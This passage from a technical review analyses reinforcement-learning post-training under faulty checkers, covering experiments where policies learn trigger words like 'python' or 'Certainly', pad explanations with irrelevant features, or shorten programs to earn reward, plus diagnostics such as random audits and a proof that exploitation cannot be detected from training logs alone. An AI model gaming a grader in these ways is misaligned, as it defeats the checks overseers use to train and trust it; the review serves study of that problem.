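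The damage also depends on how reliably a trigger earns the reward. When the checker accepted "python" only 80% of the time, the policies no longer collapsed completely, and at 50% they learned almost normally. This is probably because a correct answer always earned the reward, so once a policy was accurate enough, solving the problem earned more reward on average than using the trigger.

A lower error rate can even make the result worse. Egashira and colleagues changed the checker that accepted near misses so that it accepted only those on one side of the true value. It accepted fewer wrong answers, but the policies did worse, especially OLMo. Overestimates and underestimates can balance out when the checker accepts both, but when it accepts only one kind, every wrongly accepted answer pushes the policy in the same direction.

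The starting model could also change the outcome. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python" during training, so that loophole had no effect. But when the checker accepted near misses, its performance collapsed at most tolerances, whereas the base models' performance plateaued. It could already produce nearly correct answers, so the reward did little to improve it further. A 32-billion-parameter OLMo model followed the same pattern as the smaller one, though its runs lasted only 250 steps.

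The team then used the accurate checker for some of the steps. Using it for one step in ten largely repaired the plateaus. With "python", one step in ten only slowed the collapse, but one in two prevented it. The policies usually kept the trigger and also learned to solve the problem. The faulty checker then accepted every answer, so the training signal came only from the accurate checker.

These experiments show what certain checker errors can do, but not how common such errors are. The researchers chose the triggers and made sure that most of them earned a reward every time. Real checkers may have several weaknesses that depend on both the question and the answer, and some are hard to exploit. For instance, when the checker accepted wrong answers of a certain length, most policies learned to exploit it only partly, and the main effect was slower training.

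### Rewarding explanations with an exact score

A sum has one right answer, so it cannot show what happens when a checker measures only part of what makes a response good. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) introduces a task in which a program can measure the quality of an explanation exactly. The model being trained has to explain why a security rule allowed or blocked a request from an AI agent. Each request has ten features, such as the user's role and any previous violations, which gives 124,416 possible combinations. The program goes through these combinations to find every minimal sufficient reason, which is a set of features that determines the decision but would no longer do so if any feature were removed.

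The true score is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of cited features that are relevant) and recall (the share of a sufficient reason that the explanation covers), minus penalties for excessive length or stating the wrong decision. One faulty checker measured only whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision, so it did not penalise irrelevant ones. In a published example, the policy cited eight features, including the three that mattered. Precision was 3/8 and recall was 1, so the true score was 0.55, but the faulty checker gave 1.00.

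The team first fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on example explanations, which brought its true score on new rules to 0.731. After 150 steps with the exact score as the reward, two runs reached 0.838 and 0.905. Two runs with the checker that ignored irrelevant features showed over-optimisation in the strict sense. In one, the reported score was 0.940 while the true score had fallen to 0.667, and in the other the true score ended at 0.639. Both policies had learned to list more features.

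Another checker tested only whether the explanation stated the correct decision. The policy's explanations almost always did, so 137 of 150 steps gave no training signal. The true score ended at 0.714, too close to the starting score to show a decline. An outcome-only check can therefore saturate long before the explanations are good.

Random errors did more harm here than the results of Rad and colleagues would suggest. A third type of checker made random mistakes about whether each feature was cited. The policy still improved to 0.821 when the checker misread 5% of features, but at 15% two runs ended at 0.678 and 0.648, below the starting score. With ten features, a 15% error rate changes how the checker reads about 80% of explanations. The score is also not a simple average over features, so these errors need not cancel out as they do when a checker randomly reverses yes-or-no rewards.

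### Selection error

Training depends on differences between rewards, so Arunkumar and colleagues measured each checker's selection error, the probability that it gives the higher reward to the worse of two explanations. Equal rewards count as half an error. A perfect checker has a selection error of 0, and random guessing gives 0.5.

Suppose that four of ten features matter. An explanation that cites only two of those four has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.5 and a true score of 0.67. One that cites all ten has a precision of 0.4, a recall of 1 and a true score of 0.57. The checker that ignores irrelevant features prefers the second explanation, which is an error. Over a large set of prepared explanations, its selection error was 0.208, compared with 0.504 for the checker that looked only at the decision. Measuring selection error requires no training.

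A checker can give badly wrong scores and still have a low selection error. In one run, a checker used an outdated version of the rules and its scores averaged 0.619 near the end of training, but the true score on new rules reached 0.875, about as high as with the exact reward. In a single run where the checker was a language model with a selection error of only 0.090, the true score reached 0.865.

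The researchers summarised the damage, meaning the loss compared with training on the exact score, as

damage ≈ β · s · u

where s is the selection error and u is the share of steps in which the rewards differ. They fitted β separately for checkers that score too high on average and those that score too low, and obtained 1.81 and 0.77. For the first run with the checker that ignored irrelevant features, s was 0.209 and u was 0.547. The predicted damage is 0.21 and the actual damage was 0.20. For the outcome-only checker, the formula predicts 0.07, less than half the actual 0.16.

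The formula is less certain than these figures suggest. The team fitted it to 13 runs after the runs had finished, and the two runs with the exact reward differed by 0.067, more than the estimated damage in several other runs. When the team repeated the experiment with different software and a second model, Phi-3.5-mini, the damage from ignoring irrelevant features was positive in all ten comparisons and statistically clear in seven. But the damage ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with about 0.22 in the original experiment, and both values of β were much smaller. The team ruled out several explanations for the difference, including numerical precision, but did not find the cause.

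Three findings did replicate: the policies tended to list more features, outcome-only checking led to saturation, and checkers that scored too high did more damage for the same selection error. The ratio between the two values of β was 2.3 originally and 3.2 in the replication (confidence interval 1.0 to 10.5). Selection error therefore looks useful for ranking checkers, but not for predicting how much performance will decline.

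### Whether false acceptances or false rejections cost more

When a checker's errors follow a pattern, the evidence mostly favours the first view, that false acceptances are worse. A policy can avoid a format that the checker rejects and keep improving, but if it learns a habit that the checker always accepts, training does not discourage that habit. The exception is a checker that rejects every way the policy can answer certain questions, but this causes performance to plateau rather than decline.

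Experiments with random errors conflict on whether false acceptances or false rejections do more damage. Rad and colleagues found false acceptances worse on code, but Arunkumar and colleagues cite an experiment by Mitsuhashi and colleagues on school word problems in which false rejections were worse. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* also compared the two but concluded that its design could not settle the question.

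The experiments may disagree partly because their policies differed in accuracy. By Rad and colleagues' formula, false rejections do less harm than false acceptances when the policy's accuracy is below 50%, and more harm when it is above. Their policy stayed near 20%. OLMo spent much of its training well above 50%, and it did worse when the checker rejected half of its correct answers than when the checker accepted half of its wrong ones. The formula could also explain the word-problem result if that policy already solved most of the problems. Qwen does not fit this pattern, since it ended 1.9 points lower with false acceptances than with false rejections, although the difference is small.

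The two kinds of error can also interact. Egashira and colleagues tested a checker that had the loophole for "Certainly" and also rejected all answers in English. Qwen switched to Chinese, stopped writing "Certainly" and learned almost normally, so the false rejections protected it from the loophole. OLMo's performance collapsed completely under the same checker, although either error alone had only delayed or limited its learning. Rules like Tencent's probably make both kinds of error, so testing each kind alone may not predict their combined effect.

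### Declines that came later in training

Most of these policies either improved or got worse from early on. Performance rose and then fell in only a few runs, and for different reasons.

The Tencent curve most closely parallels that of the policy that Lv and colleagues rewarded for stock phrases. That policy's accuracy peaked at 70.21%, then declined because the policy kept reconsidering its reasoning until it reached the limit of 4,096 tokens. In one example, it had already found the correct answer but continued until the program cut it off. The reward did not depend on a final answer, so failing to give one did not lower the reward. Tencent's rule did not require a clear final answer either, so increasingly long answers could have caused a similar decline.

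Egashira and colleagues also saw a small decline after about step 200 when they used a variant of GRPO with the checker that accepted near misses. Performance had levelled off before then, and it fell as the policy gave more answers that were close but wrong. A plateau may therefore not last in a longer run. None of the experiments with controlled errors ran for more than 1,410 steps, so slow declines like this one could easily have gone unnoticed.

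Performance also declined without any added errors in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*. Llama 3.1 8B trained on the original tests peaked at 0.658 and ended at 0.505, averaged over two runs. It fell less with 10% of groups reversed, from a peak of 0.651 to 0.542. The score includes a penalty for badly formatted answers, which may account for some of the decline.

Arunkumar and colleagues had a similar problem with an early version of their training program, which used a higher learning rate, smaller groups and no limit on the size of each update. One run with the exact reward fell to 0.401, and a run with a reward that misread 15% of features fell to 0.083. With more cautious settings, the same two rewards gave 0.905 and about 0.66. Unstable training can make a modest checker error look catastrophic. A collapse under a faulty checker is therefore weak evidence against the checker unless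 a run with an accurate checker avoids collapse under the same settings.

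## How to tell the causes apart in a real training run

When a model's test score rises for several hundred steps and then falls, the four possible causes can be distinguished by their effects. If the model has learned to exploit the checker, a growing share of the accepted answers are wrong. If the checker has stopped recognising correct answers, a growing share of the rejected answers are right. If training has narrowed the model, the checker's verdicts are still accurate but the model solves questions in fewer ways. Restoring that variety should restore accuracy. If numerical errors have corrupted the updates, the decline should disappear once the sampler and the training program assign the same probabilities.

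Grading a few hundred answers independently of the checker can reveal either kind of error it makes. Confirming narrowing or numerical errors usually takes a second training run.

### Which curves fall

The trained reward is the easiest curve to start with, because every training system records it. Let J be the average reward and g its gradient. Under gradient flow, the parameters move exactly along g, so

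dJ/dt = g · g = ‖g‖²

A squared length is never negative, so J cannot fall. Moya and colleagues use this result in their analysis of exploitation, but it holds for any fixed checker, however inaccurate. Exploitation, false rejection and narrowing therefore cannot lower the trained reward by themselves, so if it falls, there must be another cause as well.

One possibility is that the steps are too large or too noisy. Let η be the step size, V the variance of the noise in the estimated gradient and L the greatest curvature of J. A standard bound says that the expected gain from one step is at least

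η‖g‖² − (Lη²/2)(‖g‖² + V)

If ηL is 0.1 and V is nine times ‖g‖², the guaranteed gain is half of η‖g‖². If ‖g‖² then shrinks to a quarter while the noise stays the same, the bound becomes negative and the reward can fall. This could happen late in a run, when the policy has solved most questions and few groups still provide a signal. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a practitioner's book on failed runs, describes a similar "late collapse", where a run at a constant learning rate is stable for about 80 steps and then fails.

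The updates can also be biased. If the average update is g + b instead of the gradient g, J changes at the rate ‖g‖² + g · b, which is negative when the component of b opposite to g is larger than g. Numerical mismatch can produce such a bias, and in the VeXact comparison the trained reward and the validation score fell together.

A KL penalty can also lower the reward, but if the reference model is fixed, this happens only when the policy moves back toward it. Gradient flow raises J − βK, where J is the reward, K is the KL divergence from the reference model and β is the penalty's coefficient, so K must fall by at least the drop in J divided by β. With Tencent's β of 0.01, a ten-point (0.1) fall in the reward would require K to fall by at least 10. If the reward falls while the policy is still moving away from the reference, the penalty is not the cause.

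With GRPO, the average reward can fall even while the training objective improves, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. For large groups, it maximises the average over questions of 2·arcsin(√p), where p is the chance that the checker accepts an answer. Suppose an update raises p from 0% to 10% on one question and lowers it from 60% to 45% on another. The transformed values change by +0.64 and −0.30, so the objective rises, although the average reward falls by 2.5 points.

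Finally, the recorded reward can fall without any change in the policy if the trainer adds tests to the checker or moves on to harder questions. DAPO's sampling also distorts the reward curve, since it keeps only groups that contain both correct and incorrect answers. To make checkpoints comparable, a trainer can score each one on a fixed set of training questions, with the same checker and sampling settings.

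If the reward on that fixed set rises while true correctness on the same answers falls, exploitation is the most likely cause. But the same pattern appears if the policy switches from a careful style that the checker often wrongly rejects to a careless one that it recognises. Grading some rejected answers as well as accepted ones distinguishes the two cases.

Comparing the trained reward with a held-out score is less informative, because the questions and often the grader are different. Verma's catalogue has at least four failures in which the reward rises and the held-out score falls. In the first, the model earns its reward with repetitive text. In the second, it drifts too far from the reference model. In the third, the loss is computed on text that a search tool returned, which teaches the model to recite that text. The fourth can happen even with a flawless checker: training and evaluation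 use different prompt templates, so the model is tested on an unfamiliar prompt format.

### Changing one thing at a time

A more direct test is to repeat the run with one change, such as a different checker, update rule, grader for the final score, or software for generating answers. It is best to start each version from the same checkpoint, shortly before the decline, so that earlier differences between runs don't affect the comparison. Several random seeds are also necessary because an unstable run may collapse at a different time when repeated.

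Changing how the final model is tested requires no further training and can reverse the conclusion about whether it improved. Verma trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with GRPO for 200 steps and tested it on AIME 2024 in two ways, before and after training. When the model always took its most likely next token, its score rose from 10.0% to 20.0%. When it reasoned at length with random sampling, its score fell from 45.8% (averaged over four attempts at the test) to 22.2% (averaged over three). The rise amounts to only three questions and could be noise, but the fall is too large to explain that way.

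People most often change the update rule, but the result can be hard to interpret, as a recent study shows. *ProRetrieval* (You, Sun and colleagues, 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to search a catalogue of 3,000 Amazon products. Given a request such as "Nike running shoes under $100", the model writes a short program that combines database filters with searches by meaning or by image. The reward has four equally weighted parts, each worth up to 1: having a valid format, running without errors, returning a correct product in first place, and staying short.

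Under GRPO, the share of test queries with a correct product ranked first peaked at 80.9% at step 300, declined after step 550, and had dropped sharply by step 1,200. Under DAPO, it peaked at 80.8% at step 420 and stayed stable. You et al. nevertheless attribute the decline to reward hacking, writing that the model discovers "degenerate programs that exploit reward loopholes", but they give no example of such a program.

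Both runs had the same reward, so the reward alone was not enough to cause a decline within that time. The comparison neither supports nor rules out exploitation. One algorithm may find a loophole that the other misses, but a different update rule could equally have prevented narrowing or reduced the noise.

The test score was also nearly identical to one part of the reward. By the peak, over 99% of programs ran without errors, so two of the reward's four parts could barely rise further. For the total reward to rise while the share of right first results fell from 81% to, say, 60%, the average length score would have had to rise by more than 0.21, which is possible only if it was below 0.79 at the peak. Plotting the four parts separately would show whether the policy traded accuracy for brevity or whether the whole reward fell.

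GRPO could plausibly encourage this trade. With four programs per query and a hit rate of 81%, at least 43% of groups should consist entirely of hits. If those programs also run without errors, their rewards can differ only because of length. Rewards of 3.90, 3.90, 3.90 and 3.91 give the slightly shorter program an advantage of 1.73, as much as the only correct answer in a group of four would get. The model could then keep shortening its programs until it drops conditions that other queries need. DAPO would avoid this if the version used by You and colleagues discards groups in which every program is a hit, but they do not say which score it uses to decide.

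You et al. instead attribute the stability to DAPO's uneven clipping, which they say limits positive updates, and to the diversity that its sampling maintains. The clipping explanation seems backwards, because their upper bound was 0.28 for DAPO and 0.2 for GRPO, so DAPO allowed larger increases in a token's probability. DAPO did limit decreases more tightly, to 0.1 instead of 0.2. The two algorithms also averaged the loss differently, so they differed in at least three ways.

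Overfitting is another possible cause. If the batch size of 32 counts queries, one pass through the 20,000 training queries takes 625 steps, and the sharp drop came near the end of the second pass. Neither algorithm declined on a second task, searching emails, but You et al. describe those runs only up to step 843. They also did not repeat runs with different seeds. They could test their explanation by running GRPO without the length reward, and then adding DAPO's three changes to GRPO one by one.

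Verma's own sequence of experiments has the same weakness. The book describes six versions of a coding agent as a series of single changes. The fifth collapsed. The sixth was stable for 146 steps, which Verma attributes mainly to a decreasing learning rate. But the sixth also had a lower initial learning rate, stronger entropy control, a KL coefficient of 0.01 and a limit of ten turns. It also learned nothing, so the changes may have kept it stable mainly by preventing it from changing.

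Even a clean comparison identifies only a necessary condition for the decline, and there may be other causes. A lower learning rate both slows exploitation of the checker and reduces noise, so if it delays the decline, both explanations remain possible. Replacing the checker is a more specific test, provided the new checker accepts about as many answers as the old one. Otherwise, the replacement also changes how many groups provide a training signal.

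### What training logs cannot reveal

Moya and colleagues prove that trainers cannot, in general, detect exploitation from the logs alone, without grading any answers. This holds even when the logs include every question, answer and reward, along with the policy's parameters, probabilities and gradients. Such logs lack only information about correctness from outside the checker.

You cannot tell from a training run's record alone whether the checker accepts wrong answers. Suppose the same run, with the same checker and random numbers, takes place in two worlds, one where every accepted answer is right and one where some are wrong. At each step, the policy writes the same answer to the same question, the checker gives the same reward, and the program makes the same update, so the two records are identical. Any alarm based only on this record would sound in both worlds or in neither, so its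 detection rate equals its false-alarm rate.

Knowing that some accepted answers are wrong does not reveal which ones. If a division of the accepted answers into right and wrong fits the record, the same division with the labels swapped also fits. A monitor that labels an answer correctly in one case therefore labels it wrongly in the other, so its chance of error is 50% or more in at least one of the two cases.

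The same swap shows that no remedy based only on the record is guaranteed to work. Such a method makes the same updates in both cases, so if it lowers the probability of the wrong answers in one, it lowers the probability of the right answers in the other. This applies to KL penalties and to penalties on the size of the reward's gradient, though they may still help on a given task.

These proofs assume that nothing about the task rules out either world. In practice, a person who sees the answer "{" to a mathematics question knows that it is wrong. Similarly, response length, entropy and KL divergence can be useful warnings because experience connects them with certain failures. Without such knowledge, a rise in KL divergence could mean that the policy is learning either to cheat or to reason.

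The alternative is to audit a random sample of answers by checking whether each one is really correct. For diagnosis, 400 accepted answers from each checkpoint are enough to estimate the share that are wrong to within about five percentage points. Another 400 rejected answers can be used to estimate the share that are correct. The samples have to be random, because an auditor who inspects only suspicious answers cannot tell whether exploitation is growing.

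Moya and colleagues also use audits to correct the training itself. Let h be the probability of the wrong answers that the audits have found. Moving against the gradient of h makes those answers rarer, but because all answers share parameters, it can also make correct answers rarer. In one of their simulations, this simple correction at first reduced both. They therefore remove the part of the correction that lies along g, the gradient of the checker's reward:

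dθ/dt = g − λ · P∇h

Here θ stands for the parameters, λ sets the strength of the correction, and P removes the component along g. At that moment, the acceptance rate grows exactly as fast as it would without the correction. If the checker accepts every correct answer, whatever probability the correction takes from wrongly accepted answers must go to correct ones. When the audits cover all wrongly accepted answers, their probability falls as long as

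λ‖P∇h‖² > ∇h · g

The left-hand side is the effect of the correction, and the right-hand side is the pressure from the checker's reward. In the digit-replacement experiment, auditing every accepted answer brought correctness to 97.2%, only two percentage points higher than when a random quarter were audited.

That task had one simple shortcut, which the audits were almost certain to catch. If an auditor checks only one accepted answer in 20, each wrong answer found must count as 20, which makes the estimated correction noisy. The guarantee also fails if the checker rejects correct answers, because the correction could make those answers rarer without anyone noticing. The method is still attractive as a diagnostic experiment. If correctness recovers when audits are the only change to a declining run, wrongly accepted answers were probably sustaining the decline.

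### Whether narrowing causes the decline

Narrowing is harder to test because outputs become less varied in almost every successful run. Entropy alone is a weak predictor of performance. Verma found that some mixture-of-experts runs improved while entropy was low. In a search agent without the book's usual entropy control, entropy stayed high but accuracy repeatedly rose and fell.

Timing seems more informative. In four failed runs of the search agent, according to Verma, the number of searches per question became erratic about 15 steps before the reward collapsed. The book concludes that strategy collapses first, but a corrupted update could disturb both the searches and the reward, with the effect appearing sooner in the searches. An erratic number of searches also doesn't show that the model was using fewer strategies. The evidence is thin, since two of the four runs never learned anything,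 according to Verma's own summary.

A better test would combine two experiments described earlier. Huang, Xu and Li prevented a collapse with Mesh Learning, which balances the model's solution methods, but they used separate programs to generate answers and compute updates. The VeXact team removed the mismatch between such programs, but they compared numerical engines and didn't test ways of preserving solution methods. The combined experiment needs four runs: GRPO and Mesh Learning, each with an ordinary sampler and with one that exactly matches the program computing the updates.

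If narrowing is enough to cause the collapse, GRPO should collapse even with the matched sampler, and Mesh Learning should prevent it. If mismatch is the cause, GRPO should stay accurate with the matched sampler, and Mesh Learning should add little. If the GRPO policy narrows with the matched sampler but stays accurate, narrowing alone cannot explain the decline seen with the ordinary sampler. Narrowing could still make a policy more vulnerable to bad updates, in which case either the matched sampler or Mesh Learning would prevent the collapse. All four runs should omit the reward that Huang, Xu and Li gave to wrong answers in a box, so that exploitation of that reward cannot affect the result.

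A test that takes less compute uses existing checkpoints. A researcher can measure how many methods the policy uses at its peak and during the decline, then prompt the declining policy to use each of the lost methods. If accuracy returns, the policy still has the ability but has stopped choosing the right method. If the policy chooses a sound method but makes mistakes carrying it out, as when the collapsed model simplified a fraction wrongly, a lack of methods is not the immediate problem. It also helps to restart training from a narrow checkpoint. The Meta study restarted one model from a supposedly collapsed checkpoint and found it little worse on average than the model from the peak.

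### Signatures of each cause

The table combines the predictions above with warning signs from Verma. These signs come from one practitioner's runs, mostly with small models, so they are better for choosing the next test than for diagnosing the cause.

| Cause | Trained reward on fixed questions | Independent grading | Other signs | Change that should prevent the decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploitation | Rises or stays high | More accepted answers are wrong | KL divergence rises; answers may become repetitive | A stricter checker, or audits |
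| False rejection | Rises slowly or levels off | More rejected answers are right | Format, length or language changes | A checker that recognises equivalent answers |
| Narrowing | High, with little variation within groups | Verdicts remain accurate | Entropy and pass@k fall; answers become nearly identical | Preserving several methods per question |
| Numerical errors | Falls with true correctness | Verdicts remain accurate | Probability ratios become extreme; gradients spike | A matched sampler |
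| Steps too large or noisy | Falls, often suddenly | Verdicts remain accurate | Entropy falls while the learning rate stays constant | A lower learning rate or larger batches |
| Mismatch with the final grader | Rises | Full answers remain correct | Format errors appear only in the evaluation | Regrading the same answers |

Several of these signs have more than one possible cause. In Verma's catalogue, a collapse in entropy and a lack of mixed groups both reduce the variation in rewards to zero. Verma identifies a lack of mixed groups when a high share of groups have equal rewards but the policy's distribution has not sharpened as it does when entropy collapses. Both old weights in the sampler and rounding errors produce large probability ratios.

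The timings in the catalogue are unreliable. Verma places the late collapse between steps 80 and 200 and cites the fifth version of the coding agent as the example, but that version collapsed at steps 18 to 22, according to its log.

### Applying the tests to the Tencent decline

Su and colleagues published only test scores for the decline under Tencent's string-matching rule, but some details they give make certain explanations more likely than others.

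The scores of much stronger models on the same test are the most revealing evidence. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a reasoning model, got 26.6% on the mathematics questions, well below the 43.4% of the untrained 7-billion-parameter model. Even on elementary school questions, it got only 27.6%. Answers that did not suit the grader, which read only the last line, or that hit a length limit are a more likely cause of these low scores than difficult questions, the explanation Su and colleagues give. If presentation can lower a strong model's score that much, it could also account for a ten-point decline during training.

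Scores also fell by similar amounts at all three school levels, dropping from their peaks by 10.0 points in elementary, 12.6 in middle and 11.6 in high school mathematics. A general change in how the policy ended its answers, or general damage to the model, would affect all three levels in this way. Losing a few specialised methods would probably have affected some levels much more than others.

Before the decline, the policy trained with the rule had learned mathematics well. At 60,000 examples, it scored 56.8% on high school questions, compared with 53.2% for the policy trained with the learned checker. High school questions had the longest reference answers, which the rule could hardly ever match, so the policy must have learned from other questions and applied the same skills to these. This counts against the idea that rejecting correct answers was damaging the policy's mathematics from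 the start, though it could have become harmful later.

If the model was exploiting the checker, the share of answers containing the reference text should have kept rising until the end, with more of the matches coming from guesses, lists or accidental numbers. Exploitation would explain why only the rule-based checker led to a decline, since the learned checker did not reward text outside the last line. It would not easily explain why the multi-subject score fell first.

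If false rejection caused the decline, the policy should still have known the answers but expressed them in ways the rule could not match. That would explain the earlier fall on multi-subject questions, where many answers are phrases. But the final grader accepts other wordings, so different wording alone should not have lowered the test score. Merely imitating the reference wording should not have produced such a low score either. Su and colleagues fine-tuned the same model to write the reference answers without reasoning, and it scored 23.1% on the multi-subject questions, while the policy trained with the rule ended at 16.9%.

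Narrowing or numerical errors could explain the decline only if their effects depended on the checker, because the policy trained with the learned checker improved throughout. The reward scaling could create this dependence. Su and colleagues divided the rewards by their standard deviation over the whole batch before subtracting the KL penalty. The paper does not report acceptance rates, but suppose the rule accepted 5% of answers and the learned checker accepted 35%. The standard deviations would be 0.22 and 0.48, so the penalty would be less than half as strong under the rule, relative to the original reward. The policy trained with the rule would then be freer to drift, and its updates would be noisier because they depended on fewer accepted answers.

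The published numbers therefore best fit a gradual change in how the policy presented its answers, which the rule either rewarded or did not penalize. If the rule rewarded the change, because longer answers had more chances to match, the change was a form of exploitation. In that case, some of the lost accuracy may be an artefact of grading only the last line. The main alternative explanation is unstable updates under a sparse reward.

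It is also unclear whether the five rows of results are checkpoints from one run or separate runs on different amounts of data, and whether a single policy learned both kinds of question. If the runs are separate, the steady multi-subject decline is much harder to attribute to chance.

Much of this could be settled without more training if the checkpoints or their test answers still exist. Applying the rule to the test answers would show whether the score it gives rose or fell after the peak. A rising score would point to exploitation or a problem with the final grader. A falling score would point to faulty updates or a failure to generalise from the training questions. Counting the answers that hit the length limit would show how many never reached a final line. A grader unrelated to the learned checker could then mark the full answers. If the decline disappeared, the policy had not lost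 its ability to solve the questions.

Testing the remaining possibilities requires new runs, each repeated with several seeds. A run with four answers to each of 100,000 questions generates 400,000 answers, which is feasible for a model of this size.

| New run | Result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the reference text only on the last line | The decline disappears | The policy exploited matches elsewhere, or stopped ending its answers clearly |
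| Use only questions with a single number as the answer, and compare the numbers | The decline disappears | The rule was unsuitable for long or varied reference answers |
| Use the learned checker, but randomly withhold rewards until it accepts as few answers as the rule | A decline appears | A sparse reward is enough to destabilise training |
| Keep the rule, but use a matched sampler | The decline disappears | Numerical errors were necessary for the decline |
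| Keep the rule, but lower the learning rate and train for proportionally longer | The decline disappears | Large or noisy steps were necessary |

The run with withheld rewards is especially useful because Su and colleagues compared checkers that differed in both accuracy and the number of answers they rewarded. If performance keeps improving in the run with withheld rewards, the rule's particular mistakes must matter.

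To test how much ability the policy lost, a trainer could also continue training from the final checkpoint of the rule-based run, switching to the learned checker and changing nothing else. If the score recovers within a few dozen updates, the policy had probably just stopped stating its answers in a form the rule-based grader could use. If recovery takes as long as the original improvement did, the policy had become worse at solving the questions.
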